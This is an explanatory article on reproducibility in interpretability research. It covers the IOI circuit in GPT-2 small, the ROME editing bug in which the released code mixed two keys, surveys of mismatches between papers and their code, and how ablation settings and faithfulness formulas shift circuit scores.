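# Reproducibility of interpretability research: code, prose and mathematical specification

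## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability finding?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down the steps it follows, so researchers reconstruct them by measuring and altering the numbers the network computes as it runs. They usually publish a claim about what a part of the model does, a number that supports the claim, and some account of how they got the number. Whether anyone else can check the claim depends heavily on that account.

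One much-studied example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The researchers reported that 26 internal components called attention heads achieve 87% of the full model's performance on their own. They also released their code.

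An outsider who doubts the 87% could download the code and run it, rewrite the test from the paper without using the code, probe the same 26 heads with a different experiment, or look for a similar mechanism in a larger model. People use the word "reproduce" for all of these, though they answer different questions. The published details also need some care, because the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference website gives the number of heads as 28, not 26.

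### Transformers, circuits and ablation

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the rest as a series of additions to that vector:

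$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

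A model of this kind is a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of another. A circuit is a part of the graph that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the total. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and each head belongs to their circuit only at certain positions.

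The usual way to test a circuit is to disable the rest of the model by ablation. This means replacing activations, the model's internal values, with values that no longer carry the information in question: zero, an average, or the values from a run on a different input. The last of these is called activation patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information about the country. This experiment can't identify which components encode that the answer should be a city, because both prompts ask for one.

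Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages and left the MLPs alone. They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The names appeared in both orders, so "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is also an IOI prompt, and the answer is again "Mary". They then measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's. The full model averaged 3.56, and the circuit differed from it by 0.46, or 13%, which is where the 87% comes from. Scores of this type measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own matches the whole model.

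Feature attribution and sparse autoencoders raise the same problems of checking. Feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. The shares depend on the baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent". For example, to measure how much income contributed to a loan applicant's score, an analyst could reasonably choose no income or the average applicant's income as the baseline. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept. The directions they learn depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite the example of refusing harmful requests, for which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good direction, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one.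 Anyone checking a claim about such a direction needs the original autoencoder, or at least its training data.

### Rerunning, rewriting and retesting

Researchers use conflicting terms for checking a finding, but the terms matter less than what changes between the original work and the check. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" from six contexts and finds them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery once swapped its definitions of the two terms. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) treats rewriting the code from scratch as a test of whether work is "robust", while *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) classes it as "replicability".

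In the narrow sense, reproducing a finding means that someone else runs the authors' code on the authors' data and checks whether the results match the published numbers. This will expose a missing file, or a figure that came from an older version of the script. Tiny discrepancies are normal because, as Raff and colleagues note, the same arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. But a rerun cannot expose a mistake in the code. If the script averages over the wrong prompts, the rerun will repeat the error and still match the published number.

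Reimplementation means writing the method anew from its description and comparing the output with the original's. New code is unlikely to contain the same bug as the original, so bugs tend to show up as differences in output, as do choices missing from the description. A difference alone does not show whether the original, the new code or the description is wrong. Reimplementation is also slow. Raff and colleagues call this whole area highly understudied, and the notable exception they list is Raff's own attempt, published in 2019, to reimplement 255 papers.

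Agreement between two programs is also limited evidence for a finding, because both may compute the same badly chosen quantity. Raff and colleagues recall a case from metric learning, a technique for teaching models which items are similar. Researchers had changed network layers and optimisers along with the idea they were testing, which made the idea look much better than it was. A careful rewrite of their code would have had the same flaw.

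Replication tests the claim, rather than the procedure, with an independent experiment. If the 26 heads do perform the task, another sensible test should also identify them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that instead gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Rerunning either study could have confirmed its numbers without resolving the contradiction.

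A finding generalises if it extends to a model that the original claim did not cover, which is a separate question from whether it replicates. Wang and colleagues made a claim about GPT-2 small. When they took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. This does not count against the result for GPT-2 small. Whether a test on a new model is replication or generalisation depends on how broad the original claim was. If someone claims that small transformers always learn a certain algorithm for addition, training a new small transformer and checking for that algorithm is replication. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes reviewing interpretability research by executing it, also scores reproducibility and generalisability separately.

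### One instruction in prose, formula and code

Each of these checks starts from some record of the method. The commonest record is prose. Every published experiment comes with a description in words, and where authors share nothing else, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) classes the work as "R1 Description", the minimal kind of reproducibility. A typical instruction might be:

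> Ablate the head with its mean activation.

The second record is a mathematical specification, a statement in formulas of what the method computes, independent of any program. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write mean ablation like this:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}(x) = \mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(x,\ \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \mathcal{D}}[\mathcal{A}(X')]\big)$$

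The formula describes running the model $\mathcal{M}$ on the input $x$ with the component $\mathcal{A}$ set to its expected value over inputs $X'$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Replacing the expectation with 0 gives zero ablation, and replacing it with $\mathcal{A}(X')$ for a single random $X'$ gives resample ablation.

The third record is code. In Python the same step could look like this:

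```python
# ref: head outputs on reference prompts [prompt, position, head, width]
mean = ref[:, :, h, :].mean(dim=0)   # one average per token position
out[:, :, h, :] = mean               # overwrite head h in the test run
```

All three look complete, but an implementer still has questions. The first is which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used the ABC distribution, which fills the IOI templates with three unrelated names. They didn't use the IOI sentences themselves because each one repeats a name, so the average would still carry the information that a name has occurred twice, which the circuit is supposed to compute. Li and Janson give this variant a separate formula, with $\mathcal{A}(\pi(X'))$ inside the expectation, where $\pi$ turns a prompt into its neutral counterpart. The prose instruction fits both versions. The code specifies which prompts are used, but in whichever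 file builds `ref`.

The average also depends on how token positions are handled. A head produces a vector at every token, and the ninth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another, so Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. Suppose, for simplicity, that a head outputs 4 at some position in one template and 0 at the same position in another. The averages within templates are 4 and 0, but the pooled average is 2, which the head never outputs at that position in either template. The Python line above gives the intended result only if `ref` holds prompts from a single template, and it doesn't check this. Changing `dim=0` to `dim=(0, 1)` would merge all the positions into one average without raising an error.

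Finally, a program estimates an expectation over a distribution by averaging a finite sample. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the original test used around seven examples per template, and that sample size is among the choices that affect the faithfulness score.

The phrase "87% of the performance" is equally ambiguous, because the percentage can be taken before or after averaging over prompts. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues define their performance measure as an average over prompts, so averaging comes first. Even simple success rates can mislead. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)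 gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI, while Wang and colleagues report that it prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time. The difference is probably that the correct name must beat every other token to count as a success in the first measure, but only the other name in the second.

Code leaves fewer such gaps, but it records what the authors did and often not what they meant. A reader who finds `dim=0` cannot tell whether it was deliberate. Formulas can also be wrong. In an appendix on GPT-2's architecture, Wang and colleagues correctly explain in prose that each MLP reads the residual stream, but their pseudocode on the following pages passes the MLP only the output of that layer's attention heads. Rai and colleagues have the same mismatch between a sentence and the equation beneath it. Anyone who built the network from these formulas would get a different model from GPT-2.

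### Why wrong implementations go unnoticed

Someone would soon notice that mistake. The released weights would almost certainly produce gibberish in the wrongly built network, and everybody knows roughly what a language model's output should look like. Interpretability researchers rarely have such a check. Nobody has the true list of heads that GPT-2 small uses for IOI, so an analyst who averages over the wrong prompts gets a somewhat different circuit or score that still looks like a finding.

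Sharkey and colleagues warn that faithful explanations are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that some gradient-based attribution methods gave results that depended on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. An attribution method should report the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation, so an explanation that highlights exactly what an expert would look at may still be wrong about the model. Researchers can know the true answer when they work with synthetic data, or with small networks whose weights they set by hand or compile from a known program,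 but most people want explanations of other models.

For real models, researchers rely instead on scores such as faithfulness, which can also mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that when two circuits are the same size, a faithfulness score can favour the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. They argue that this happens because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the conditions under which the remaining parts operate.

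Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they knocked out all the name mover heads at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contribute little to this task, compensated. Most programmers who saw such a small drop would suspect that the ablation code had not run.

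## What happens when the code does not compute the published equation?

Sometimes the code is at fault. In 2022, a popular method for changing a single fact in a language model was published with a correct equation and code that computed something slightly different. The code passed its developers' tests, and other researchers used it for about two years before two groups independently traced a strange failure to the difference.

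*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test a hypothesis about where models store facts. The paper gives evidence that when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer depends critically on the MLPs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "Space Needle". If so, changing the weights of one such MLP should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris without changing other facts it has stored.

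### The published update

An MLP contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. The vector that enters $W$ is the key, which represents the subject. The vector that comes out is the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject. To store a new fact, they compute a key $k_*$ and a value $v_*$ and replace $W$ with

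$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The residual, $v_* - W k_*$, is the difference between the value the memory should return and the value it returns now. $C$ is the uncentred covariance matrix of the keys, which records how large ordinary keys are in each direction and which directions vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number. The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

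Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. Many other updates would do the same, but this one is chosen because it interferes least with everything else in the memory. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes this precise: among rank-one updates that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, this one adds the least variance to the layer's output, assuming that ordinary keys follow a normal distribution with covariance $C$. The guarantee holds only if the same key appears everywhere in the formula.

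The model's internal state at "Space Needle" depends on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues compute the key by generating 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, putting each one in front of the subject, and averaging the resulting keys. They find the value by optimising an output vector so that the model predicts "Paris" while its predictions for "Space Needle is a" change little.

### What the released code computed

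Call the averaged key $\bar{k}$ and the key of the bare prompt, with nothing in front of it, $k^{\circ}$. The published method uses $\bar{k}$ throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code used both, and added this matrix to $W$ instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - W k^{\circ})\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top k^{\circ}}$$

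For example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let $\bar{k} = (1, 0)$ and $k^{\circ} = (0.1, 1)$. The published denominator is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$, and the code's is $1 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 1 = 0.1$. For the same residual $r$, the published update is $r$ times the row $(1, 0)$, and the code's update is ten times larger, $r$ times the row $(10, 0)$.

The discrepancy can be much worse than that, because the denominator in the code can come arbitrarily close to zero. It is a product of two different vectors, which is near zero when they point in unrelated directions. The published denominator is a kind of squared length, so it is positive for any nonzero key.

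The same numbers show why the fault was hard to spot. Applied to the bare key, the code's update gives $10r \times 0.1 = r$, exactly the correction needed. This holds for any pair of keys, because the denominator cancels just as it does in the published version. Asking the edited model the bare question therefore tests the faulty update on the input where it is exact. The averaged key receives $10r$, ten times the correction needed. Every other input whose first coordinate is 1 also receives $10r$, even if it is unrelated to the Space Needle.

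Using the bare key throughout would have been safe, because the problem comes from mixing the two keys. In the example, the bare-key update is $r$ times $(0.1, 1)/1.01$, about the same size as the published one. Anyone who reimplemented ROME from the paper would have got the stable version, and would probably have wondered why its updates were sometimes so much smaller than the original code's.

The papers also define the key slightly differently. Meng and colleagues' formula puts the random text before the subject alone, while Gupta and colleagues put it before the whole query phrase. For a prompt like "The president of the USA is", the words before "USA" could change the key.

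### Why only some edits broke the model

Mixing the keys does little harm when they are similar, as they usually are. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 ordinary edits with edits that wreck a model, all drawn from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for destructive ones. In the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, it averaged 12.78 and 0.04. The numerators differed by at most about a factor of two in these models, so the tiny denominators explain most of the damage.

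Yang and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The worst single edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68.77 to 26,084.66. When they used the averaged key throughout, each of the edits that had destroyed the model left its perplexity at 70.71 or lower.

In nearly all the destructive cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as "Paris" might be in "Paris is the capital of". Because attention only carries information forwards, the first token can attend only to itself, and its internal vectors differ from those of later tokens. First-token vectors are also much like each other. At the layer that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, they lay an average distance of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens. The bare key of a one-token subject at the start of a prompt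 comes from this cluster, but the averaged key never does, because random text always precedes the subject.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the problem prompts, the keys moved back among the ordinary ones. Three newer models, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, did not collapse under the edits that had made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse. Their tokenisers insert a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too.

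It is less clear why first tokens are so unusual. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J. Llama2-7b also has its own small group of destructive edits, 21 out of 21,919, in which the subject ends with a full stop. Using one key throughout prevented those collapses too, but Yang and colleagues did not work out what causes them.

On the formerly destructive cases, the correction kept GPT-2 XL intact but inserted the new fact only 5.19% of the time, whereas ordinary edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time. The corrected update attaches the fact to the averaged key, but the bare prompt produces a very different key. Yang and colleagues raised the success rate to 100% by putting one of the random snippets before the test question, which makes the test match the edit. A user who types the question without a snippet usually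 still won't get the new answer, and even with the snippets only 16.88% of the paraphrase tests succeeded.

Wording can also shift keys elsewhere in the prompt. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared GPT-J's keys for the subject in original and reworded prompts across 500 examples, and concluded that ROME is sensitive to the variation. Correcting the code does not remove this weakness.

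### Five thousand edits in a row

Gupta and colleagues found the faulty formula while investigating why ROME edits sometimes made a model collapse. Earlier studies, including one by Gupta, had edited the same model repeatedly with ROME and found that a single edit would eventually leave it unable to recall earlier edits, accept new ones or do other tasks. Researchers called these "disabling edits" and took them as evidence that ROME could not safely edit certain facts. That conclusion was reasonable because several groups had seen the collapse, but they had all used the same implementation. Gupta and colleagues first searched ROME's optimisation objective for a reason why some updates were so large, and turned to the code only after finding none.

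They compared three versions on the same 5,000 CounterFact facts: the original code, one with the averaged key throughout (r-ROME), and one with the bare key throughout (p-ROME). In the first test they made each edit separately, and in the second they made all 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages, which measure how often the model prefers the new fact to the old one, how often it does so when the question is paraphrased, and how well it preserves unrelated facts.

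| Version | GPT-J, single edits | GPT-J, 5,000 sequential edits | GPT-2 XL, single edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 89.32 | 57.53 | 89.35 |
| Averaged key throughout | 92.22 | 80.20 | 89.18 |
| Bare key throughout | 91.42 | 75.64 | 87.15 |

The discrepancy makes almost no difference on single edits. The original code scores slightly lower on GPT-J and has the best score on GPT-2 XL. Someone who had found the discrepancy early and run the usual single-edit test on GPT-2 XL could well have decided that it was harmless.

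Single-edit tests missed the fault for three reasons. Destructive edits are rare, so they barely change an average over thousands of facts. Each edit starts from an undamaged model, so a destructive edit affects the result for only one fact. The basic success measure uses the bare prompt, for which the faulty update returns exactly the intended value. But when edits are made in sequence, one destructive edit ruins the results for all the edits before and after it.

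The overall score for sequential editing combines a strong result on inserted facts with a weak one on unrelated facts. With the original code, the model preferred the new fact in 62.43% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With the averaged key throughout, it did so in 97.92%. But this version scored only 59.52% on unrelated facts, compared with 80.62% after single edits. The correction prevented the sudden collapse and preserved the inserted facts, but much of the model's other knowledge was still damaged. Gupta and colleagues accept that performance still degrades over long sequences of edits and treat this as a limitation of ROME itself.

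### Which conclusions the fault affects

Claims about the stability of ROME depend on the code. If a model collapsed after repeated edits with the original program, that result describes the program and is weak evidence about the published equation. The same applies to any ranking that placed ROME below other editing methods because of such a collapse. Researchers have also used ROME in work on interpretability and on making models forget information, and those results are worth rechecking where they involve one-token subjects or long sequences of edits.

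The fault doesn't affect the causal tracing experiments, which gave Meng and colleagues their original evidence about where the model stores facts, because those experiments never change the weights and so never use the update. They added noise to the subject so that the model tended to lose the right answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought it back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The experiments do have debatable settings of their own, such as the amount of noise.

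The editing results are a slightly harder case, because Meng and colleagues also used them to support the idea that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Their argument rests on single edits, and the corrected versions do about as well on those, so the argument is roughly as strong as before, except for subjects at the start of a prompt.

Both groups released corrected code, but neither paper tracks whether editing libraries adopted it. Later papers that use ROME don't necessarily show which version they ran. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025), for instance, prints the update with the averaged key throughout, but that was already the published formula in 2022, so it is compatible with either version of the code. A user of an editing library has to open the function that computes the update and check that the residual, the row vector and the denominator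 all use the same key. A quick test is to edit a one-token subject at the start of a prompt in GPT-2 XL and see whether the perplexity rises sharply.

### How often papers and code disagree

People noticed ROME's fault because its consequences were so dramatic. Most mismatches probably have less obvious effects, and researchers have only recently started to count them.

The most useful count for machine learning comes from *ReproBridge* (2026), because it covers papers assembled for a reproduction benchmark rather than papers with known errors. AI agents compared 1,029 reported results from 36 papers with the released code. They recorded 238 contradictions, which involved 669 of the results (65%). A contradiction counted only if the paper explicitly stated one thing and the code did another, as with ROME. The agents separately recorded missing code and details the paper never mentioned. They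 rated at least one contradiction as highly severe in 25 of the 36 papers.

These numbers warrant some caution because the agents read the code without running it, humans did not validate the findings, and nobody measured how much each contradiction changed a result. One project used a learning rate ten times higher in the code than in the paper, which may have changed the results a great deal or hardly at all. Other problems appear as soon as someone runs the code. In one project, the released program gave all 10,000 validation images the same label and produced a loss of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303.

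Human checking suggests that mismatches are common, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) assembled 129 discrepancies in 20 papers for *SciCoQA*, more than six per paper, after checking by hand the additional ones that models found. However, they drew the 20 papers from a collection of papers already known to have discrepancies. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran *Dude*, an automated detector, on 20 recent conference papers and found 45 valid discrepancies. The detector catches about 80% of the known cases in *SciCoQA*, so it probably missed some.

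*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) used a stricter filter and got a lower number. Agents audited 36 papers, and human reviewers decided which problems to send to the authors. They sent 20, concerning ten papers, and 14 of these were about missing code. All ten teams reported updating their code. Authors also tend to agree when shown a specific mismatch. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) found inconsistencies in 13 papers, 57% of those studied, and authors confirmed 14 of the 16 reported to them. The most common cause was that the public code or data was not the version used for the paper.

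When paper and code disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, argue that the paper conveys the ideas and the code must support it faithfully. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, advises readers to treat a number printed in a paper as a hypothesis about the code. Abuelsamen compared robotics papers with their repositories, found eight cases where the two gave different values or terms, and wrote to the authors. One confirmed that the code had produced the results and that the paper's description was imprecise. With ROME, the equation described the better method, but the code had produced the published numbers, so readers needed the code to know what Meng and colleagues had tested.

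Running the code would not have revealed at least one of Abuelsamen's eight cases. In that case, the paper described a training reward that penalised errors in an object's rotation, but the released code set those errors to zero. The paper's success measure checked only the object's position, so a rerun could have matched the reported success rate without revealing that the rotation penalty was missing.

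## Which testing choices change how well a circuit appears to explain a model?

A published score can match its code exactly and still depend on choices that another careful researcher would have made differently. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit, which is correct for the test they ran. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score of 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name as strongly as the full model's does. A score above 100% means that it favors the correct name more strongly than the model's does, and a score below 0% means that it favors the wrong name.

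### Seven choices in a single test

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation test and treat the metric as a seventh. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues chose.

| Choice | Common options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads and MLPs; heads split into their separate inputs; MLP neurons; sparse features | attention heads |
| Component | nodes; edges; whole paths | nodes |
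| Replacement value | zero; mean; value from another prompt; noise | mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | all; specific ones | specific ones |
| Direction | remove information from a normal run; restore it to a corrupted run | remove |
| Set | the circuit; everything outside it | everything outside it |
| Metric | logit difference; probability; accuracy; KL divergence | logit difference |

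KL divergence here measures how far apart the circuit's and the full model's next-token probabilities are. The options in the first six rows allow 384 combinations, although some make no sense, such as restoring lost information by inserting zeros. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known papers, including the ones that introduced ROME and the IOI circuit, and found that no two had made the same choices. Even specialists find the choices hard to record. For a circuit that completes Python docstrings, Miller and colleagues' comparison lists a test that restores the circuit's activations to a corrupted run, but their appendix describes one that ablates everything outside the circuit.

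A node test replaces a head's whole output, so every later component receives the replacement. An edge test replaces only what one later component receives from that head. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, with a connection from A to B but none from A to C. A node test keeps the outputs of all three heads, so C still receives A's real output, whereas an edge test replaces what C receives from A. Path tests are narrower still, isolating single routes from input to output, but they are often impractical because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

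*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the most common forms of ablation as replacing activations with zero, with their mean, or with activations from another input. Zero ablation deletes everything a component outputs, including information that is the same for every prompt, while mean ablation deletes only what varies between the reference prompts. Every ABC prompt calls for a name, so a mean-ablated head can still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. Wang and colleagues also tried zero ablation and found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation.

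The direction and the set together determine what a good result looks like. If researchers ablate the circuit in a normal run, the model should fail at the task, and if they ablate everything else, it should still succeed. If they restore the circuit's original activations in a corrupted run, where the model fails, the right answer should return. Ablating the rest and restoring the circuit both measure how well the circuit reproduces the model, but their results can differ. Restored activations also reach later components outside the circuit, so information can get to the output by routes the circuit doesn't include. Ablating every edge outside the circuit blocks those routes.

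### What moved the IOI score

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. Most people would probably have expected it to fall, because an edge test cuts more connections than a node test of the same heads. Some of those extra connections may work against the correct name, which could explain the rise. Wang and colleagues' circuit also specifies token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis ablates edges at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

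Inserting values from a single ABC prompt, rather than an average over many, also gave systematically lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for node tests. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, lowered the score too.

The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. This is consistent with the effect of using single-prompt values, because an average over one prompt is that prompt's value. An average over seven prompts, roughly what the original test used for each template, is between a single value and a true mean, and it probably still depends partly on the names in those prompts.

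The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first than on prompts that mention the answer first. Scores varied even more between individual prompts. In some conditions the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its overly high scores on some prompts offset its low scores on others.

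Part of a model can outperform the whole. The usual explanation, which *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives, is that if the components outside a circuit suppress the right answer on balance, removing them strengthens it. The IOI circuit itself includes two "negative name mover" heads that lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit without these heads and without the backup heads that take over when the main name movers fail. Judged by faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is the better explanation, because its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46.

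Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because of a different test, completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The larger circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, and the naive one did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, some sets left the larger circuit and the model 3.09 apart, and the naive circuit did about as badly.

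Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. The docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a small four-layer model, scored much better in edge tests that used mean values than in those that used values from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues later ran an edge version of this circuit with values from other prompts, it gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit in the same kind of test.

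In the other case, a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything ablated to the mean, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With values from another prompt, the fully ablated model and the circuit both scored 0%, because the other prompt always featured an athlete from a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. A replacement value can therefore add misleading information as well as remove useful information. This doesn't refute the original work, which aimed only to find where in the model the recall happens.

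### One word for several formulas

Researchers who agree on every ablation setting can still score a circuit differently. In the earlier example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues compare the averages, which are both 2.5. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares the outputs on each prompt and then averages the distances, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

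| What the formula computes | Result | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of the averages | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the ratios | 137.5% | 100% |
| Average absolute difference | 1 | 0 |

The two percentages differ because they weight the prompts differently. The ratio of the averages weights each prompt in proportion to the full model's logit difference, which gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 200% = 100%. The average of the ratios weights both prompts equally, so a prompt on which the model barely prefers the right name can dominate the result. If we add a third prompt on which the full model has a difference of 0.01 and the circuit has 1, its ratio is 10,000%. The average of the ratios jumps to 3,425%, while the ratio of the averages rises only to about 120%. Wang and colleagues' order of averaging is more stable, but it hides the circuit's error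 of about 1 on every prompt.

Many newer papers also subtract the score of an "empty circuit", meaning the model with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness this way:

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{C}$ the circuit, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same ratio with mean ablation. Subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference stops a circuit from getting credit for what a fully ablated model can already do, but it makes the score depend on the reference prompts a second time.

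*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) also studied IOI, but its corrupted prompts swap the roles of the two names instead of introducing three new ones. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3. If neutral prompts leave the empty circuit at 0, the score is 75%. If swapped names push the empty circuit to −4, the score is 87.5% for the same circuit output. Tigges and colleagues accepted a circuit once it reached 80% of the full model's performance, so a difference of this size could decide whether a circuit passes.

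Faithfulness can also change sharply when its denominator, the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, is close to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much faithfulness changes when researchers redraw only the test prompts. The median change was 5.6 percentage points, but it was about 122 points in one task where the empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model.

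The ablation used to set the zero score also does not always match the one used to test a circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets the zero score by ablating every attention head and MLP neuron, but tests a circuit by ablating only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards. The attention heads and earlier neurons stay intact during the test, so a circuit containing no neurons could score well above zero.

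Papers also treat overshoot differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) caps faithfulness at 1, so a circuit at 150% gets the same score as one at exactly 100%. Mueller and colleagues point out that people use faithfulness both to find the parts that help with a task and to reproduce everything the model does, good or bad. They therefore use two metrics, each combining the scores of circuits of many sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so overshoot raises it. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so overshoot counts as an error. The community competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted both.

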